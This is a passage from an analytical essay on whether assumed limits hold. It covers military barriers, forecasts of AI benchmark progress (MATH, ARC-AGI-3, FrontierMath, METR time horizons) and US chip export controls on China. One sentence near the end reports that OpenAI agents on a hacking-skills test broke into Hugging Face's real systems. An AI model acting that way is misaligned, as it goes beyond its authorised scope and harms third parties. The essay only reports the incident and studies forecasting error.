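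The quality of the data would limit how reliable any such rate could be. The agency logged more than 400 problems while preparing the computer version. For example, the Brusilov offensive of 1916 was recorded as both a stalemate and a win for the attacker. When a second team of historians researched 61 battles with suspicious data again, its figures differed substantially from the originals in almost every case.

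*Survivability, Lethality, and Mobility Requirements of Military Vehicles Conducting Future Wet-Gap Crossings* (2026) scores daily reports on the war in Ukraine by how much they deal with river crossings, and compares the scores with visually confirmed equipment losses. This can help show how much equipment is lost in crossings, but not what share of crossings succeed.

No sound rate exists, then, for how often barriers hold. Even a perfect battle database could not supply one, because it would record who won and not how long the planners had expected the obstacle to last. It would also leave out every attack that a commander considered and abandoned, including Sea Lion. Suppose that attackers win 63 per cent of the crossings they attempt, as in Italy, but attempt only one in ten of those they consider:

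rivers crossed, as a share of those considered = 0.1 × 0.63 ≈ 6 per cent

The one in ten is invented, but it shows how far apart the two rates could be.

### What the books leave out

*Combat Databases*, from Lawrence's Dupuy Institute, makes a similar point that people remember the exceptional cases and forget the norms. The bias towards failures is large even if historians miss some of them. In the earlier invented example, 20 barriers in 100 failed, and histories included every failure but only one success in ten, which made the apparent failure rate 71 per cent. If histories include only nine in ten failures, readers find 18 failures and 8 successes, and the apparent rate is still 69 per cent.

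A reader who finds that 69 per cent of recorded barriers failed can work backwards only by knowing how much more attention failures receive:

| Chance that a failure is in the books, relative to a success | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 69% |
| 3 times as high | 43% |
| 9 times as high | 20% |
| 30 times as high | 7% |

Reading more books with cases chosen in the same way would make the reader more confident in the 69 per cent figure without making it more accurate.

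The failed crossings of the Rapido and the Donets complicate the selection view, because both are famous even though the river held. Writers seem drawn to disasters, whichever side suffers them. A barrier's success is most likely to go unrecorded when an attacker sees the river and goes elsewhere without trying to cross.

### Expecting too much of new technology

Planners also make the opposite mistake of expecting engineers to overcome an obstacle that then holds. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), part of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, collects American examples.

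The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which uses electricity instead of explosives to fire a projectile. Officials called it revolutionary. But heat wore out the barrels quickly and ships could not supply enough power, and the navy cancelled the gun in 2021. The airborne laser, carried on a converted Boeing 747, was meant to shoot down missiles soon after launch. A secretary of the air force suggested that it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. But the aircraft would have had to circle inside enemy airspace, and the Pentagon mothballed the laser in 2011.

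The most confident claims were about missile defence. In 1966 the secretary of the army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a system to stop Soviet missiles. A successor system opened at one site in 1975 and closed within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. In the 1980s the Reagan administration began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the whole country. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, argued that the goal was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to any problem. The programme spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no weapons.

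Clarke and Lin both picked forecasts that went wrong, so neither collection shows how often forecasts fail. Readers might conclude from Clarke's examples that experts underestimate technology, and from Lin's that they overestimate it. Lin also points out that people hear little about innovations that proved not to be worth the trouble.

He reconciles the two errors with a rule named after the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Satellite navigation fits this rule. A government audit criticised the American GPS programme in 1977, and portable receivers weighed eight kilograms in the 1991 Gulf War, but the US military now worries that it depends on GPS too much. The rule fits the earlier cases less well. Japan adapted its torpedoes within months of Stark's letter, and the Soviet bomb came nearly four years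 earlier than the CIA had forecast.

Some of the optimism may have been insincere. A programme manager who admits to serious problems may lose funding, and the army secretary made his claim at a hearing on the defence budget. Lin accepts that outsiders usually can't tell a sincere forecast from a sales pitch.

In one of Lin's examples, officials overrated their own technology and underrated a rival's. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. American policymakers assumed that for a generation nobody would match their skill at making small warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973, and because its missiles were larger, they could carry more warheads. Lin attributes the mistake to motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome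 one.

That explains why a government might trust a barrier that saves it money, but not why Halder overestimated the Meuse or why Egypt's planners expected 10,000 deaths at the canal. Neither had any reason to want the obstacle in front of them to be strong.

### What a list of failures can show

One success is enough to disprove a claim that something is impossible. If a torpedo worked in 42 feet of water at Dakar, 75 feet was not an absolute minimum depth, however many other drops had failed.

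Planners can also use a list of failed barriers to learn what to look for. Rivals used substitutes at Pearl Harbor, at the Suez Canal and in the Soviet search for ore, so it makes sense to ask what else a rival might use. But planners can't tell from the list how often substitution works, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Germany also tried substitution in 1940, with river barges in place of landing craft, and few people remember this because the barges never sailed.

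Planners whose barriers held may have shared the same traits as those whose barriers failed. If Sea Lion had succeeded, historians would probably cite the tanks sent to Egypt as proof of British complacency. Comparisons within one battle, such as the different crossings of the Meuse, avoid part of this problem because they include places where the barrier held. Defending forces covered the Channel, the Donets and the Dnipro, as the delay view predicts, but three selected cases are not enough to measure how much that cover helped the barriers hold.

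Planners can still make some decisions without knowing the failure rate. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking whenever:

cost of the precaution < chance that the barrier fails × loss if it fails

At the lowest failure rate in the table above, 7 per cent, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than 7 per cent of the loss it would prevent. At the highest rate, the limit is 69 per cent. People whose estimates of the failure rate differ tenfold should therefore still agree on the precautions that take the least effort, such as setting a date to review an estimate. They have more reason to argue about precautions that tie up large forces, such as keeping several good divisions behind a river that the enemy may never try to cross.

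## Have predicted limits on AI capability failed?

People who forecast AI progress often give a number and a date, which few military planners did, so benchmark results can show how far off their forecasts were. These forecasts can also show whether people misjudge the limits of AI as the French staff misjudged the Meuse, and whether developers got past those limits by substitution. Most of them are not barrier assumptions in the strict sense, because nobody gave up a defence because of them.

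### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2025

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. At the time, the best language model answered 6.9 per cent of the problems correctly. A computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics got about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent.

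Hendrycks and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that they estimated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 per cent, which they called impractical.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, then commissioned a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. In August 2021 professional forecasters began competing for prize money by predicting the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. They expected 12.7 per cent in 2022 and did not expect to see 50 per cent until about 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent:

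actual time ÷ expected time ≈ 11 months ÷ 46 months ≈ 0.24

That is close to the ratios for the French staff's estimate of the Meuse (0.17) and Groves's longest estimate for the Soviet bomb (0.19). But the ratio depends heavily on the exact deadline, because Google published the winning result on the last day, 30 June. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the best published score would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

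The result came from Minerva, a model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They made it by further training PaLM, an existing Google model, on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. They then had Minerva answer each question many times and took the most common answer.

| Parameters | PaLM | With technical text (Minerva) | With voting as well |
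|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

This was substitution, because the extra training and voting raised the smallest model's score to nearly three times that of the largest PaLM, which had more than sixty times as many parameters. Larger models still scored higher in every column, but the estimate of 10³⁵ assumed that developers would change nothing else. Bickerton made the same kind of mistake about the Moon rocket, though Hendrycks and colleagues were more careful, since they wrote that progress would probably need new algorithms.

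Their paper had already reported that a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained first on practice problems, did about as well as one 130 times larger without that training. A forecaster who took this seriously would have considered a sudden jump more likely. It was harder to foresee that writing out steps would help, because in 2021 models became less accurate when they did this before answering. Minerva also wrote out its steps, using a prompting method that other researchers published only after the contest opened.

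Forecasters then overcorrected. The median prediction on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the best score on the MATH dataset would be 76.3 per cent in June 2023, but the result was 69.6 per cent (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*). The rules excluded models that could run code, and one such model scored 84.3 per cent within weeks. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8 per cent, according to the resolution of another Metaculus question (Barnett, 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*).

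Steinhardt's contest covered three other benchmarks. Progress by June 2022 was much faster than expected on a set of multiple-choice exams and somewhat faster on a test of understanding videos. It was slower than expected on a test of whether models can recognise images altered to fool them.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A forecasting tournament held in 2022 gives a broader sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 participants worked through four stages, earning rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events.

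Superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The competition's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own.

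One unlikely event does not prove a forecaster wrong, since things with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. But superforecasters also gave low odds to the scores that models reached on three benchmarks: 9.3 per cent for MATH, 7.2 for the multiple-choice exams and 20.1 for a reading test. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be:

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003

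The four outcomes were not independent, because the same advances drove them all. Even if they always occurred together, the chance of all four could be no higher than that of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3 per cent. The experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 0.2 per cent if the outcomes were independent, and at most about 8.6 per cent if they always occurred together. Both groups were probably too pessimistic about AI progress, and the superforecasters more so.

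The Olympiad result also came from substituting one method for another. In 2024 Google's specialised systems came within a point of gold by working in a formal proof language, but they took up to three days on some problems. The 2025 models worked in ordinary language within the competition's time limit. Their developers had used reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out long working. This method became prominent only with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, so forecasters in 2022 could hardly have assessed it in detail. Like Comte before the spectroscope, they could only have allowed more room for methods that nobody had yet found.

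The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. The tournament therefore does not support Clarke's general claim that experts underrate what is possible. On the 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

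### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC Prize foundation designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. In its second series, ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the best models scored under 5 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

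ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the AI's number of actions on each level with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players:

score for a level = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

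An AI would score 4 per cent if it finished every level but needed five times as many actions as the human. The best model at launch scored 0.37 per cent, so it was failing at most levels rather than solving them slowly.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
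| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low official score had puzzled the company because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material when it grew too long, and reported that they tripled the model's score. Tripling to 38.3 per cent implies a starting score of about 13 per cent, so OpenAI's comparison did not start from ARC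 Prize's official 7.8 per cent.

ARC Prize later tested Astra with similar settings, in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in this harness with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the other. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that other harness. In the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Better memory therefore raised the score more than extra reasoning did, which makes this another case of substitution.

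Scores can depend on whether such settings contain human knowledge about the test. Researchers at Duke University built a harness by hand for one known game, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts settings that every customer can use for any task. Strands Agents, a software team, claims 99.95 per cent for Opus 5 with the team's own general-purpose harness, but this is a vendor's figure.

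According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had also expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had set this human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public before it launched ARC-AGI-3. It had not said how long the gap would last, so no ratio can be calculated, but the gap closed within six months of the launch.

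Some forecasters expected progress this fast. In July, when the record was 7.8 per cent, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend on the chart continued, the benchmark would be solved by the end of the year. It is not yet solved under the Standard harness. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported 62.7 per cent under that harness and 99.9 per cent under the other.

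Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may come from training on similar games, which Anthropic could have done because it finished Opus 5 after the benchmark's format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

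A low score on a new benchmark is also weak evidence of a lasting limit, because designers deliberately choose tasks that current models fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, finds that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and researchers checked it.

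### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in November 2024, models solved under 2 per cent of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. In 2025 Epoch invited about forty strong students and specialists to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to solve 23 of the questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than the average team but lower than the teams combined.

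Epoch added an even harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Its 50 problems were meant to resemble research, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98 per cent.

The two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. Some early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the questions or their listed answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch keeps some back. Neither the errors nor OpenAI's access could account for most of a rise from 5 to 98 per cent. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from larger models and how much from reasoning training or tools, because OpenAI has not published a breakdown like the one for Minerva.

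### The length of task a model can finish

Benchmarks that reach their ceiling cannot show how fast AI is still improving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure meant to avoid this. It times skilled people on software and research tasks that last from seconds to many hours, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

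chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. A one-hour horizon does not mean the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. On that trend, the best model a year later should have reached:

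1 hour × 2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3 hours

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching that level took 12 months instead of the 25 months implied by the trend, a ratio of about 0.48. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain because METR has few tasks that long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Forecasters who knew this record well still guessed low. In mid-January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that by early March this already seemed clearly too conservative. No model had yet passed 24 hours on METR's measure, so she was judging from the pace of improvement. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal. At first she thought this prediction had failed, but on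 closer study she found the case more ambiguous.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The claims so far concern scores, but some researchers argue for a deeper limit, that language models cannot really reason. Apple researchers made a much-discussed version of this argument in *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models that had received reasoning training, using puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step.

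One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain point both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

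Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied within days. He argued that the models ran out of room to list every move, or stopped because the list was too long, and that they could write a short program that printed the full solution. He also pointed out that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve some versions of another puzzle, about getting pairs of people across a river, that had no solution. Lawsen listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, and later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

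A Spanish-led group repeated the two disputed tests in July 2025. When the group used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models easily solved those with more than 100 pairs. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages, so limited room for output explained only part of their difficulty.

Simple arithmetic explains much of what remains. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete them without a mistake only about a third of the time:

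0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a small, cheap model and asked it for one move at a time. Several copies of the model voted on each move, and the system accepted a move once it had a large enough lead. They gave the model the method for solving the puzzle, but Apple had also done so in one of its tests. This was another case of overcoming a limit by substitution, this time by changing how the model's work was organised.

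Apple's narrower finding, that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in a single answer, holds up better than the conclusion many readers drew from it. Meyerson's result does not show that one model can do so alone, or that the model could have discovered the method. Astra's games are better evidence on whether a model can discover a method, because nobody told Astra the rules. ARC Prize describes it working out how unfamiliar objects behaved and inventing a shorthand to plan its moves. Opus 5 had more trouble with one puzzle than its predecessor did, which is a reason to doubt that such skills carry over to every new problem.

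### When people expected too much

METR also ran the best-known experiment in which people overrated AI. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. For work that would otherwise take an hour:

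expected time with AI = 60 × 0.76 ≈ 46 minutes

actual time with AI = 60 × 1.19 ≈ 71 minutes

Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The sample was small and unusual, since they knew their projects better than any new programmer or AI would. But random assignment makes the result much stronger evidence than a survey of users.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It estimated that AI cut the time taken by 18 per cent for programmers from the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which it helped most. The slowdown may therefore be another finding that held for less than a year.

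*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, also ran ahead of events. It imagined AI taking over AI research during 2027, with a model that could outperform the best programmers by March of that year. For mid-2025 it gave a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model then scored about 75. When the forecasters graded themselves in early 2026, they found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the 23 months from April 2025 to the superhuman programmer would become:

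23 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 35 months

That would put it in early 2028. A one-year error would be much smaller than Groves's, but it is too early to know whether this part of the scenario will come true at all.

Some dates on Metaculus have also moved later. In spring 2023 its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system in about 2026. By July 2026 their median date was August 2028, although models had improved greatly in between. The definition may explain some of the delay, since it requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a type of Turing test that few people run. But Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, Metaculus forecasts for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five. They also warn that the field has few resolved forecasts to check any of its methods against.

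Forecasters erred in both directions. They most often underrated AI on tests with clear answers that a computer can check. They overrated it when the outcome depended on people using it in their own work, or on a chain of developments that all had to happen on time. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, many of them chosen because the result was surprising.

### Scores and use

A high score does not show that a system is useful, and this objection applies to nearly all the failed limits above. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real open-source projects. About 38 per cent of its solutions passed the automatic tests, but none was good enough for a project to accept without further work. Some had poor documentation and others included too few tests of their own, faults that a benchmark based only on the automatic tests would not have detected.

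ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own benchmark, whose games have fixed rules and clear goals, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. OpenAI defines general intelligence by the ability to do economically valuable work, but EconoTimes notes that the company reported no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seemed intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one person's impression of the model's usefulness, which scores alone would not have revealed.

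The objection is strongest against claims about the economy, because adoption can lag far behind invention, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. It is much weaker against a claim that AI cannot do something, because a single success can refute it, as at Dakar. Some abilities have also had effects outside the laboratory without anyone adopting them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

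Forecasters could reduce the confusion by predicting test scores and practical usefulness separately. For software, they could give one date for when a model will pass the automatic tests on most tasks of a certain length, and another for when project maintainers will accept most of its work unchanged. If the model passes the tests earlier than predicted but maintainers accept its work later than predicted, the forecasters underrated the model but overrated how quickly it would become useful. They should also state which tools and settings count. ARC Prize scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI scored it at 38.3 per cent, so a forecast of "under 10 per cent" would have been right under ARC Prize's set-up and badly wrong under OpenAI's.

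## Have limits on advanced chips held back China's AI?

China's shortage of advanced chips is another supposed limit on AI. The US government has more at stake in it than in benchmark forecasts, which led nobody to give up a defence. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run large models, and of the machines that make those chips. These restrictions were meant to create a shortage, as was the wartime effort to buy up the world's uranium.

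### What officials wanted from the controls

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), given three weeks before the first rules, President Biden's adviser said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

The Commerce Department's export-control agency announced the rules on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy and to make high-end chips with military uses. Officials named weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons, and faster and more accurate military decisions, as well as surveillance of Chinese citizens. The rules covered equipment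 for any Chinese factory making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. (These figures are names for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer generation.)

Officials have revised the rules several times. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the bureau closed loopholes and added radar, signals intelligence and jamming to its list of military concerns. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it said it aimed to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

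The words "slowing" and "lead" describe a delay barrier, but some commentators expected the limits to do more than delay China. An article in Time argued in 2022 that losing American chips put China's future as an AI superpower "in jeopardy", and CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, described the rules as "designed to freeze" China's advanced chip production.

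None of these official statements gave a number of months or years, so we can't calculate a ratio of actual to planned time. The controls also differ from most of the earlier barriers because the government did not rely on them alone. Sullivan's speech described a $52 billion programme to make and develop chips in the United States. In Dewar's terms, the controls are a shaping action meant to prolong a shortage, and the revisions are an attempt to maintain the controls' coverage.

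### Why chips looked like a barrier

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon. The finest line they can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light and on the aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the machine can focus:

finest line ≈ *k* × wavelength ÷ aperture

Here *k* reflects the quality of the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The older method uses deep ultraviolet light, and the newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV):

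deep ultraviolet: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

extreme ultraviolet: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

A factory without EUV can still make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different masks. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance to spoil the chip.

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200–300 million, and that ASML makes about 70 a year. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated the market for chip-printing machines, never produced a commercial EUV system. A single supplier in an allied country is much easier to control than many sellers. Washington began pressing the Dutch in 2018 to block EUV sales to China.

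The size of training runs was the other reason for confidence. The calculation that goes into a model is roughly:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × time × share of time in use

A developer with slower chips can use more of them or wait longer. But thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange data constantly, so slow links waste much of the chips' speed. The 2022 rule therefore restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly. According to Time, American companies had designed more than 95 per cent of the AI chips in use in China.

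### The Huawei phone

On 29 August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese company already under US sanctions, began selling a phone called the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that its main chip was a 7-nanometre-generation chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The chip was well past the 14-nanometre threshold, and the phone went on sale less than eleven months after the controls began.

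The chip disproved the belief that 7-nanometre production required EUV, but evidence against that belief had been available for years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, had made its first 7-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet light in 2018. In July 2022, three months before the controls, TechInsights had reported a similar SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. As at Dakar, evidence against an absolute barrier existed before the planners committed themselves.

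The phone revealed much less about how many AI chips China could make. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that September that she had no evidence of 7-nanometre production "at scale". A simple model of manufacturing explains why this mattered. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area of the chip)

Suppose a factory's chips average 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a rate invented for illustration. About 61 per cent of phone chips of one square centimetre would work, but only 5 per cent of AI chips six times as large. Manufacturers can save some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts, but a factory that makes phone chips profitably may still be very bad at making AI chips.

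### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024, and the following month it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Many investors took this as a sign that AI needed fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

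DeepSeek had reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at a rental rate of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The $5.6 million figure covers the training run that produced V3. According to DeepSeek's own report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek later said that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, again excluding the research behind it. The $5.6 million is therefore not comparable to an American laboratory's annual budget, which covers much more than one training run.

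DeepSeek also used American chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule by keeping most of the speed of its best chip, the H100, and slowing the links to other chips. The bureau's 2023 revision dropped link speed as a test, which brought the H800 under control, but DeepSeek had 2,048 of them for V3. Its engineers wrote software to work around the slow links. They also built the model so that only a small part of it is active for each word or piece of a word:

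active share = 37 billion ÷ 671 billion parameters ≈ 5.5 per cent

DeepSeek substituted better engineering for better hardware. This reduced the value of the chips China lacked but did not eliminate it, because competitors with more chips could read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money.

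### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, adds that the team finished it in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from second-hand machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

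ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to build its own machine. He was already wrong if he meant a machine that produces the right light, but he may still be right if he meant one that chip factories can use. Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would "have" the bomb were similarly unclear about what "have" meant.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology went on sale in 2019. On the two Chinese dates:

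for 2028: 3 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.17

for 2030: 5 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.28

China could plausibly develop an EUV machine faster than ASML did, because it knows that the method works and has ASML's parts and former staff, much as the Soviet Union had stolen designs. But the remaining work is harder to copy, because the mirrors have to be extremely precise and keeping particles out of the machine takes long practice. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that China was unlikely to have a machine for mass production within the next decade.

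A separate Chinese company claimed an output of 15 watts for its EUV light source and expected to need three to five more years to bring it to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, a report from autumn 2026. Some early ASML production machines had light sources of 125 to 150 watts, measured more strictly, and even that was too little for high-volume manufacturing. The Chinese company did not switch on its light source at the demonstration, and the Shenzhen story depends on unnamed sources, so outsiders know little about how close either project is to a useful machine.

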